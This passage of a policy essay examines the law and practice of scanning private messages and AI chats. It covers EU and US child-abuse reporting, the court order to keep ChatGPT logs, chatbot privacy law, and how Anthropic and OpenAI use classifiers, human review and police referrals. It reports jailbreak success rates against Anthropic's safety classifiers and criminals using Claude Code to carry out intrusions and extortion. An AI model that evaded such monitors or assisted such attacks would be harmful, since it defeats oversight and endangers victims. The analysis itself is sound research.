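The benefits are large too. The German government told the Bundestag (2025) that a considerable share of solved cases depends on such reports. Anyone who wants to end voluntary scanning has to explain how the police would otherwise find the offenders behind the 106,353 relevant reports.

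In August 2022 *The New York Times* described the case of a San Francisco father whom Google had mistakenly reported for child abuse images. In February 2021 he photographed an infection on his toddler's genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photographs to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them. A Google employee reviewed them, and the company reported him and closed his account. He lost his email, his telephone number and years of family photographs. The police obtained his data with a warrant and concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google refused to restore the account.

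Hash matching would not have flagged these pictures, because they were new. Human review did not prevent the mistake, because the reviewer saw roughly what the classifier had detected, a naked child, and did not know about the nurse's request. The police learned of the request only by investigating him.

### Europe's temporary exemption

In Europe, voluntary scanning needs special permission. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of communications, and in December 2020 a change in the law extended that protection from telephone companies to webmail and messaging apps. Scanning for abuse images then lacked a clear legal basis, and Facebook suspended it in the EU. In 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption that allowed companies to scan, and in 2024 it extended the exemption to 3 April 2026.

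The European Parliament first backed a second extension, to August 2027, by 458 votes to 103, according to European Interest's *Parliament supports extending voluntary online child sexual abuse rules*. In late March 2026, however, it voted by a majority of one to reject automated assessment of unknown material, according to Patrick Breyer, a former member of the Parliament and a leading critic of scanning, quoted in a later update to Tsai (2025), *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, could not agree in time, and the exemption lapsed on 3 April.

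The exemption returned in July, which Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, credits to a political manoeuvre by the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola. The governments gave final approval on 23 July, and the new exemption runs to 3 April 2028. According to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), France complained that the exclusion of encrypted messages was too broad but consented so that "alerts can resume", which suggests that at least some companies had stopped reporting during the gap.

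The new law, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), permits companies to scan for known images, new images and grooming. It excludes audio and end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. An employee must confirm a new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it, but a match with a known image needs no such check. Companies must publish their error rates, offer users a way to complain and tell them clearly about the scanning.

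Software may scan text for patterns that point to abuse, but it must not be able to "deduce the substance of the content". It must identify signs of grooming from objective factors, such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child.

### Client-side scanning and Apple's abandoned plan

End-to-end encryption prevents hash matching on a server, because the server receives only scrambled data. Client-side scanning instead checks the file on the user's phone or computer, before the app encrypts it or after the app decrypts it. The encryption remains intact, but a program on the device can report what the user sends.

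In August 2021, Apple announced a system for detecting child abuse images on iPhones. As a phone uploaded photographs to iCloud, Apple's storage service, it would have compared them with a list of known abuse images. The phone would have attached an encrypted result to each picture, and Apple could have read the results only once an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then have checked the pictures before Apple reported the user to NCMEC. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

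Researchers soon extracted the hashing program from Apple's software and produced pairs of different pictures with the same hash, so someone could in principle send a victim harmless pictures that would set off the system. Apple replied that a second check on its servers would catch these. The more serious objection was that a phone that can search for abuse images can search for anything whose hash is on the list, and users cannot inspect the list. Apple promised to refuse government demands to add other material, and to use only hashes supplied by at least two child-protection organisations in different countries. These promises would give users little protection if a law compelled Apple to break them.

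Apple postponed the plan within a month and dropped it in December 2022. In 2023 it explained that scanning everyone's private data could create new openings for thieves and lead to demands to search other content. A group of cryptographers had argued in 2021 that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device, as *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) recounts. This objection is persuasive even if the matching makes almost no mistakes, because it concerns who controls the search.

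### The fight over "Chat Control"

The exemption was meant to last only until the EU agreed on permanent rules. The Commission proposed those in May 2022, in a regulation critics call Chat Control. It would have let authorities order a service to search its users' messages for known images, new images and grooming, even on encrypted apps. In practice, searching encrypted messages would have meant client-side scanning. The Parliament rejected that approach in 2023, and in November 2025 the governments also dropped compulsory scanning from their position.

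The governments and the Commission now want to make voluntary scanning permanent, which would let companies search everyone's unencrypted messages without suspicion. The Parliament wants searches to target particular users, with a judge's approval, and to cover only known abuse material. Its plan is close to a telephone wiretap order, while the governments' plan resembles current American practice. A company would have to obey a judge's order, but most people's messages would not be searched. Under the governments' plan, a company could decline to scan, but its users would have no say if it chose to.

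*EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that talks on 29 September 2026 produced no agreement on private chats. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) explains that Ireland, which chairs the Council, said it had no mandate to accept targeted orders for private messages. A German diplomatic cable of 18 November recorded that at least nine governments wanted voluntary scanning to cover all three kinds of material.

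Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but that may change. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Ireland has proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to a leaked document. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning. Its president also objects that mass surveillance is incompatible with the rule of law even when companies conduct it voluntarily. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. The next round of talks is due on 8 December. If it fails, the July exemption stays in force until April 2028.

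### What carries over to AI chats

A provider can use hash matching to recognise a known abuse image uploaded to a chatbot, just as an email company would, with the same low risk of confusing two pictures. Possessing the image is generally a crime in itself, so a correct match is strong evidence. Hash matching can't detect newly generated images because they aren't on any list of known images, so the provider has to rely on a classifier or block the request.

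Monitoring text for dangerous intentions is much closer to detecting grooming, but harder. A grooming detector can compare two people's ages and examine how one responds to the other. A chatbot user is talking to a machine, so the conversation has no potential victim whose age or replies might help. Someone who describes a killing may be planning one, writing a novel or venting anger, and in most cases the words are lawful. The reviewer therefore has to predict what the person will do. Few people who write such things go on to attack anyone, so even an accurate classifier can flag mostly harmless users.

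Europe's conditions for scanning text would be difficult for an AI company to meet, because a language model used as a monitor interprets what people mean, which the July law forbids. But that law and the confidentiality rule behind it cover messages between people, so they probably don't apply to conversations with a chatbot. General data protection law still would. Europeans may therefore have stronger protection against scanning when they email a friend than when they talk to a chatbot.

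The American arrangement is easier to copy. Requiring providers to report credible threats they already know about would not by itself make them government agents. Ordering them to search every conversation for threats might, and it could put the resulting prosecutions at risk. Any reporting duty should also avoid the imbalance in section 2258A, under which a company faces fines for failing to report but almost no consequences for reporting an innocent person. Matching and a quick look by an employee prevent many mistakes with known images, but the same incentives would encourage companies to report ambiguous text to the police when they are unsure about it.

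### The five answers for private messages

1. **Must the provider serve everyone?** No. Email and messaging companies may close accounts, though those that scan under the EU exemption must tell users how to challenge a closure.
2. **May it read content?** In the United States, companies may scan for abuse material. In the EU they may do so until April 2028 under strict conditions, but not in end-to-end encrypted messages.
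3. **Must it read content?** No. Section 2258A imposes no duty to search, and scanning under the EU exemption is voluntary. The Parliament's proposal would allow compulsory searches aimed at suspects.
4. **Must it report what it finds?** Yes, for child sexual exploitation. American providers must report it once they have actual knowledge, and companies using the EU exemption must report every verified suspicion.
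5. **Is it liable for what users do?** Generally not for the messages themselves. An American provider can be fined for knowingly failing to report abuse material, but not for failing to look for it.

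## The court order to keep ChatGPT logs and the legal privacy of AI conversations

Email companies decide whether to scan users' messages and, for the most part, how long to keep them. In May 2025, OpenAI lost control over how long it kept ChatGPT conversations when a judge in New York ordered it to keep those that users had deleted, because several newspapers thought the logs might contain evidence.

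### From deleted chats to 20 million conversations

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for building AI products from its journalism without permission or payment. Other publishers later joined the case. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which could show how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. In January 2025, they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of the logs.

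Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order OpenAI to preserve all its chat logs. She asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, and by May it still had not said whether it would. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

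OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Lightcap (2025), explained in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the order suspended these deletions for free accounts, the Plus, Pro and Team plans, and many developers. It did not affect Enterprise and Edu customers, or businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores prompts.

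The next day, OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and it then appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein. In its objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), OpenAI called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and said that no evidence in the record justified it. Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some people would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That seems a weak reason to keep everyone's deleted chats, since people also delete conversations about their health or their marriage. The better argument for the order is that deleting chats could permanently destroy evidence, while OpenAI can keep them without showing them to the other side. Lightcap said that only a small, audited legal and security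 team could open the saved data.

The two sides eventually agreed to end the order, and from 26 September 2025 OpenAI could resume deleting chats. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep what it had already saved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep saving chats from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers had named. Many of these domains were small news sites.

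By then the publishers were also asking to see conversations. The *Times* first demanded 1.4 billion of them, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, then tried to hand over only the relevant ones. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Stein affirmed her order on 5 January 2026 (Lee, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026). Stein reasoned that because users had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI, they had a weaker privacy interest than people whose phone calls were wiretapped, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026).

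A spokesperson for the *Times* said that "no ChatGPT user's privacy is at risk", because OpenAI had anonymised the chats and a protective order limited their use (Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*). These safeguards are real, but removing names does little to protect someone who has pasted in a CV or described a rare illness and the town where he lives. OpenAI's own data collection also weakens its position. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, remarks in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data to begin with.

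OpenAI handed over the sample. In March 2026 Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). At the start of November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could end without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

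The users whose chats were handed over were not parties to the lawsuit, and the case is not entirely unusual. OpenAI notes that Anthropic was willing to produce five million conversations in its own litigation. *The Washington Post* found at least 12 cases in two years in which chatbot histories served as evidence, according to *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026). A court can override a company's promise to delete chats. Users are best protected when the provider never stores the conversation, as under OpenAI's zero data retention agreements.

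### Is a chatbot a communications service?

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the main American privacy statute for email. It restricts electronic communication services, which let users send or receive electronic communications, and remote computing services, which offer the public computer storage or processing. Section 2702 of title 18 forbids both from disclosing the contents of users' communications, apart from listed exceptions, and section 2703 sets out how the government can compel disclosure. The Act doesn't restrict a model provider that is neither kind of service.

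The first difficulty is whether a prompt counts as a communication when only software receives it. The statute's definition of an electronic communication covers nearly any "transfer of signs, signals, writing, images, sounds, data, or intelligence" over a network and does not mention a human recipient. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) argues from the Act's history that Congress meant to protect people who upload data for their own storage or processing, and that a prompt therefore counts even if there is no second person. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) adds that courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website's server as electronic communications for more than twenty years. Pfefferkorn would also protect the model's reply, because it too reveals the substance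 of the exchange.

It is harder to say whether the company is one of the two protected kinds of service. Federal courts held in 2001 and 2005 that Amazon and the airline JetBlue did not become communication services just by exchanging data with their own customers online. A model provider could look similar, because its users are also communicating with the company itself. But JetBlue's customers wanted a flight, whereas chatbot users want the provider to process their text, so "remote computing service" is the more natural label. Lawyers on a panel summarised by the law firm Perkins Coie thought many chatbots were probably both kinds of service.

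The Act protects customer data held by a remote computing service only if the service holds it solely to provide storage or processing to the customer and has no authority to look at the contents for other purposes. Companies that train new models on their users' chats may not meet these conditions.

A California case shows what could follow. Adrian Pina, awaiting trial for his brother's murder, wanted the brother's social media messages for his defence. In *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), the California Court of Appeal held that Snap and Meta could not use the Act to refuse, because they could access and use their customers' content for their own business. Pell and Salgado wrote in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* (2024) that the decision upset decades of settled understanding. EFF and two other organisations asked the California Supreme Court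 to reverse it, arguing that people can reasonably expect a provider not to pass on their messages even though it can access them.

EFF has the stronger argument, at least as policy. Under the appeal court's reasoning, a company becomes freer to disclose its users' conversations the more it inspects them for its own purposes. The Act would probably no longer restrict any large chatbot provider, and users would lose its protection because of monitoring they had little say in.

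If the Act does cover chatbots, it is unclear why the *Times* could obtain 20 million conversations through ordinary discovery in the New York case. Courts have generally held that private litigants can't use a subpoena to get the contents of messages from a provider, and a conversation without a name attached is still the contents of a communication.

### When the provider is a party to the conversation

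The Wiretap Act, which limits what telephone companies may listen to, covers the interception of messages in transit. It exempts any party to the communication, unless that party's purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. A telephone company is not a party to its customers' calls, but ChatGPT users send their messages to OpenAI's own system, so OpenAI can argue that it is a party and cannot intercept its own conversation. A wiretap claim against a provider for running a classifier on its own chatbot's traffic would probably fail for this reason.

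The exception protects a provider less when its model runs inside another company's product. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), customer service callers to companies such as Verizon complained that Google had used AI to listen in. A federal judge in California let their claim proceed under the state's wiretap law because Google could use the calls for its own purposes and so could count as an outsider. By the same reasoning, when a pupil uses a tutoring app, the company that supplies the model might be eavesdropping on a conversation between the pupil and the app's maker.

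Users have also begun to sue over disclosure to outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI asked a court to dismiss one such suit, arguing that the user had consented by accepting its privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026). Embarq raised a similar defence against its customers in Kansas. In September two users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at other companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

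Calling the provider a party creates a problem under the Stored Communications Act, which lets a service disclose a message with the consent of its sender or of "an addressee or intended recipient". If OpenAI is the recipient of every prompt, it could in principle consent to disclosing them itself. To avoid that result, a court would have to treat the company as a participant under one half of the 1986 law and as a custodian of someone else's words under the other, which is an awkward but fairly accurate description of the service.

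### The third-party doctrine, from bank records to phone locations

The Fourth Amendment applies regardless of those definitions, but it protects only against the government. The main obstacle to applying it to AI chats has been the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer could not object when the government obtained his records from the bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied the same rule to the numbers a person dials, because nobody has a legitimate expectation of privacy in information "he voluntarily turns over to third parties" (quoted in Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case*, 2026). Applied literally, the doctrine would leave every stored chat without Fourth Amendment protection.

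Courts have not applied the third-party doctrine literally to messages. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the government obtained some 27,000 of a man's emails without a warrant. The Sixth Circuit held that he had a reasonable expectation of privacy in them, as he would in letters and telephone calls, even though his email provider could read them. It struck down the parts of the Stored Communications Act that allowed the government to get emails without a warrant. Best Lawyers, a legal directory, applies the ruling to prompts, which a user also writes and entrusts to a provider.

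In *Warshak*, the Sixth Circuit said that a provider's stated intention to "audit, inspect, and monitor" its subscribers' emails might make an expectation of privacy unreasonable. This reservation matters more for AI than it did for email. Chatbot providers' policies contain similar language, so a prosecutor could argue that users who accepted such terms gave up their constitutional protection along with their contractual privacy. The court left that argument open.

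Two Supreme Court decisions make the argument harder to win. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had collected 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone locations from his mobile company. The Court held 5–4 that police needed a warrant, because the records gave a detailed picture of his life and he could hardly avoid creating them. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) describes how the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a geofence warrant, which makes a company identify the phones in a certain area at a certain time. The Court held 6–3 that this was a search even though it covered a short period.

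Okello Chatrie had turned on Google's location history himself, so the government argued that he had shared it voluntarily. Justice Kagan answered that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). More than a billion people use chatbots, so typing a question into one is about as ordinary as carrying a phone. The decision is in tension with Stein's remark in January that ChatGPT users had voluntarily disclosed their conversations, although he was deciding a dispute between private companies, where the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply.

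The Supreme Court has not ruled on chatbot conversations, and the way a service works could affect the outcome. The Perkins Coie panel warned that a judge might find that users have less privacy when they use AI agents or plug-ins that pass the conversation to several companies.

### Warrants for prompts

In practice the American government has been getting warrants. In the best-known case, from 2025, a man suspected of running child abuse websites told an undercover agent about prompts he had given ChatGPT. The Department of Homeland Security then obtained a warrant that required OpenAI to find the account behind them. The FBI has also served a warrant on xAI for a suspect's prompts to Grok, but it already knew whose account it wanted.

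Pfefferkorn notes that the application in the OpenAI case cited the Stored Communications Act. She reads this as a sign that the government thinks the Act applies, but admits that the agent may have copied his usual template for email warrants. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent before the company discloses content. xAI's policy is vaguer and also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

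OpenAI reported that governments asked it for user data 71 times in the second half of 2024, and that it gave them information from 132 accounts. Pfefferkorn calls the volume "shockingly minuscule" for a company of its size. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI sent the child-protection centre NCMEC more than a thousand times as many reports as those 71 government requests. So far, the police have learned far more from what OpenAI volunteers or must report than from what they have demanded.

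A warrant to identify whoever typed a given prompt could change that. If OpenAI can find the one account that typed a particular sentence, it can presumably list every account that asked how to make a particular poison. Geofence warrants grew in the same way, until they made up more than a quarter of the warrants Google received in the United States. Google then changed how it stored location data so it could no longer comply. Pfefferkorn hopes AI companies will resist before the practice becomes routine, and expects years of litigation over how *Chatrie* applies to them.

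### The emergency exception permits disclosure and does not require it

The Stored Communications Act bars the providers it covers from giving police a conversation just because it looks suspicious. Section 2702(b)(8) lets a provider disclose content to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. The provider decides this without a judge and may release only communications that relate to the emergency.

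When Congress first wrote this exception in 2001, it required a reasonable belief in an "immediate" danger. A year later it dropped the word "immediate" and accepted a good-faith belief. A company that calls the police only when it sees signs of an imminent attack therefore sets a somewhat higher bar than the statute does. Vague worries still don't qualify, because the danger must require disclosure without delay.

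The section does not require disclosure, so a provider that reads a credible threat and does not report it has not broken the Act. Pell and Salgado would have Congress state that the main disclosure exceptions are permissive. That would keep the government from treating a power to help as a duty, but it would also leave the decision about a stranger's safety to an employee of the provider.

This exception also makes the dispute over definitions important. If the Act does not cover a chatbot, the company can pass on conversations without an emergency, including ones that merely make a reviewer uneasy, as long as its own terms and other privacy laws allow it. People who want AI companies to report less therefore have a reason to want the Act to apply.

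### Altman's "AI privilege" and *United States v. Heppner*

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the preservation order by writing that society needed to consider an "AI privilege", and that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. A privilege is a rule that keeps certain confidences out of court, even when they would help to establish the truth. IBTimes UK's *'AI Chats Should Be Private'* reproduces his posts from that week.

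The case for a legal privilege for AI conversations is that people already use chatbots as they would use a professional, often because they can't afford one, and will be less candid if a prosecutor may read the transcript. But existing privileges protect conversations with people who have duties, and model providers owe their users no comparable duties. A lawyer who betrays a client can lose his licence, and a therapist in some states may have to warn a potential victim.

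The proposal would also suit OpenAI's interests. A broad privilege could have kept the logs from the *Times*. It might also obstruct families like Adam Raine's, whose case depends on what ChatGPT told him, unless the privilege belonged to the user and passed to his parents. The company could still read the conversations, because a privilege would only stop courts from demanding them.

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with fraud, used Claude to work out possible defences, and the FBI found the resulting documents when it seized his devices. In February, Rakoff (2026) ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that neither the attorney–client privilege nor the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, kept these documents from the prosecution. He reasoned that Claude was not a lawyer, that Anthropic's terms did not promise confidentiality, and that Heppner's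 lawyers had not told him to use Claude.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and a threat to people who rely on AI tools for legal help. They ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator to talk to his lawyer would also lose the privilege. Their criticism is strongest on confidentiality, since Gmail's terms don't promise absolute secrecy either, yet nobody thinks a client waives the privilege by emailing his lawyer. The point that Claude is not a lawyer is much harder to answer, because a defendant who plans his case with a well-read friend has no privilege.

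The *Heppner* ruling may be narrow. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* suggests that the result could have differed if a lawyer had directed the work, or if the defendant had used a business version of the AI tool with a promise of confidentiality. It compares the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a federal court in Michigan protected material that a plaintiff without a lawyer had prepared with AI. The two rulings can be partly reconciled because disclosure to a third party generally waives attorney–client privilege, but waives work-product protection only if it makes the material likely to reach an opponent.

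### European users had rights that the order overrode

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to nearly any handling of personal data, whether or not a chatbot counts as a communications service. A provider therefore needs a lawful ground to store a conversation, scan it or pass it on. Saving somebody's life can be such a ground. Users can ask a provider to erase their data, although it may refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim. The ePrivacy Directive, which restricts the scanning of private messages, probably adds little to these rules for chatbots.

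The GDPR also provides that a foreign court's order does not by itself justify sending personal data abroad. OpenAI nevertheless kept Europeans' deleted chats for four and a half months because a judge in Manhattan ordered it to. On its website, the company responded to the question of whether this broke European law by saying only that it had to follow the law and was challenging the order. The settlement ended the hold on Europeans' chats, but OpenAI continued to hold Americans' chats.

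### The five answers for stored AI conversations

1. **Must the provider serve everyone?** No. Neither the Stored Communications Act nor the GDPR imposes a general duty to accept customers.
2. **May it read content?** In the United States, generally yes, since the provider is probably a party to the conversation and its terms allow review. In the EU it needs a lawful ground under the GDPR.
3. **Must it read content?** No. But a court can make it keep conversations, search for particular ones and hand them over.
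4. **Must it report what it finds?** Not threats of violence. Section 2702(b)(8) lets an American provider disclose them in an emergency. The duty to report child sexual exploitation is separate.
5. **Is it liable for what users do?** Privacy law leaves that to other rules. It can make a provider liable for disclosing a conversation unlawfully, which in the United States depends largely on whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots.

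## How Anthropic and OpenAI monitor conversations, and what they report to police

OpenAI and Anthropic search their users' chats for signs of misuse. Their own terms of use allow this, so they don't need a court order, as the newspapers did to see ChatGPT conversations. No American statute requires the companies to look for threats of violence, so they decide what to search for, who reads what the software finds, and when to call the police.

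### From a classifier's score to a call to the police

Classifiers search conversations first. Anthropic explained in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that many of its classifiers are Claude models prompted or trained to recognise one kind of violation, and that several can check the same conversation at once. For some automated tasks, another program summarises each exchange and then summarises the summaries, because some violations, such as a spam operation, may be visible only across many exchanges.

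If a conversation scores high, the system may stop the reply or add instructions that steer the model towards a safer one, without anyone reading the conversation. Since May 2025 Anthropic has used blocking classifiers to keep its most capable models from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested an earlier version. Attempts to extract forbidden answers succeeded 86 per cent of the time without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them, while refusals in ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. A needless refusal may inconvenience a user, but it doesn't involve the police.

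OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it sends conversations about possible violence against other people to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account and refer serious threats to the police. It said at the time that it did not refer users who might harm themselves, out of respect for their privacy. The company changed its threshold for police referrals in 2026. Anthropic's published rules bar employees from opening conversations by default, except when users submit feedback or staff are enforcing the usage policy. A classifier's flag can therefore lead to a person reading a user's conversations.

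Anthropic normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, but its retention rules allow it to keep a conversation flagged as violating its policies for up to two years.

Anthropic's public documents give different impressions of when it will contact the police. Its privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, lets the company disclose information when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property", as Constantin reports. A support page describes a narrower exception, for an emergency that "may result in imminent physical harm or death", according to *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026). The two texts don't strictly conflict, because the support page is about requests from governments, but someone who read only that page would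 expect Anthropic to contact the police only in an emergency. The privacy policy also covers damage to property, which the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act does not.

### Business customers can buy their way out of storage

When developers use OpenAI's models through its programming interface, OpenAI normally keeps their prompts and the models' replies for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Approved customers can get a zero data retention agreement instead, and Anthropic offers similar agreements.

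Providers can scan conversations even under zero retention, because a classifier can check text while the model is processing it. Anthropic keeps the classifier's results even when it keeps nothing else. OpenAI still scans images for child abuse material and may hold a suspected image for review. But if a classifier flags a possible plan for a shooting, reviewers have no saved conversation to read.

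How much Anthropic can review therefore depends on the app, even when the words and the model are the same. Anthropic may review a diary that someone keeps in the ordinary Claude app. If she used a diary app whose maker had a zero-retention agreement with Anthropic, the maker could read her entries, but Anthropic would have little to review. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want such agreements. But the exemption depends on the customer's contract rather than the risk its users pose, and individual users rarely have the bargaining power to get such a contract.

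### Clio, which studies conversations in bulk

Anthropic also has a tool, Clio, for learning how people use Claude without having employees read their chats. Tamkin and colleagues at the company described it in 2024. A Claude model notes features of each conversation, such as its topic and language. Software then groups similar conversations, and Claude writes a title and summary for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio drops groups that are too small and also checks for summaries that could identify someone. Analysts can then explore a map of the topics at different levels of detail.

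When the researchers tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. In real traffic, it found a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. Anthropic removed the accounts because their overall pattern of use broke its rules, although no single conversation did.

Anthropic also used Clio to find false positives from its classifiers. They had flagged people asking for help with their own CVs, apparently because a CV is full of personal information, and some Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat statistics.

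This kind of analysis limits what employees see, though software still processes every conversation in the sample. It can't stay fully anonymous when used for enforcement, because Anthropic had to trace the spam to particular accounts before it could remove those accounts. The company said it did not use Clio's results to punish anyone automatically. Clio is clearly better than having staff read transcripts for gathering statistics on how people use chatbots, but the company can't use it to determine whether a single frightening message is sincere.

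### What the threat reports have caught

Both companies publish reports on organised misuse. OpenAI began publishing them in February 2024 and had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025. These included influence campaigns, scams and hackers who used ChatGPT to improve their tools.

Anthropic's August 2025 report described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal demanded ransoms, some of more than $500,000. Press accounts collected by the AI Incident Database describe Claude as driving the whole attack, from reconnaissance to breaking into networks.

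In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. The group had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. Over ten days the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic's report lacked the technical details others would need to check it.

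Anthropic published a longer report on 10 September 2026, covering cases from December 2025 through August 2026. The cases had ties to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen and ranged from cyberattacks to state surveillance and biological research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic (2026) tried to estimate how much Claude had increased the speed, scale and depth of each operation. The company said it had blocked all the malicious activity it identified and shared information with governments and other firms (Associated Press, 2026).

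These reports are the best evidence that monitoring can prevent serious harm. They can't be used to estimate what share of misuse the companies catch, because nobody knows how many operations the companies missed. The hacking cases were also easier to judge than most threats of violence. Someone who tells Claude that he wants to shoot people may have taken no steps to do it, whereas a hacker who uses Claude to break into a bank commits part of the crime on Anthropic's servers and leaves a record of it.

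### A threat against Anthropic's chief executive

One Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. Anthropic banned the account and contacted the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) takes these details from *The San Francisco Standard*, which had obtained the police report. According to that report, Anthropic told officers that the man intended to kill its employees. He told the newspaper that he had been joking, and he had not been arrested or charged when it published its story on 4 September.

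Common Dreams also reports that the police received no transcripts of the chat. Officers therefore had to rely on the company's account of what the user meant, even though his defence was that the company had misunderstood his tone. Handing over the relevant messages would have further reduced his privacy, but it would have let the police check the company's account.

Anthropic called the episode "our safeguards process working as intended". Its decision to report is easy to defend, because any employer would call the police about a customer who claimed to have a rifle and to be targeting one of its staff. Days after the messages, security guards reportedly stopped a man in its lobby who said that an executive would be killed. The delay is harder to explain, though nobody has said when a reviewer first read the messages. If someone read them on the Friday and believed them, Anthropic was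 late in reporting them on Tuesday.

Anthropic was also both the monitor and the intended victim, which gave it an unusually strong reason to act, and perhaps a reason to interpret the words less charitably than if the target had been a stranger. Common Dreams also reports that the company had advertised for an intelligence specialist whose work would include "attempting to predict incidents before a crime occurs". The advertisement suggests that Anthropic wants to anticipate threats as well as respond to them, but it doesn't show that the specialist would read users' chats.

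### The Florida diary

The woman in Florida wrote her first message at 5:10 a.m. on Saturday 26 September, saying she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Shortly after 1 a.m. the next day, she wrote that she had got a new gun. Prosecutors filed a charge on 30 September. Dellinger reports that she faces up to 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The court set her arraignment for 2 November.

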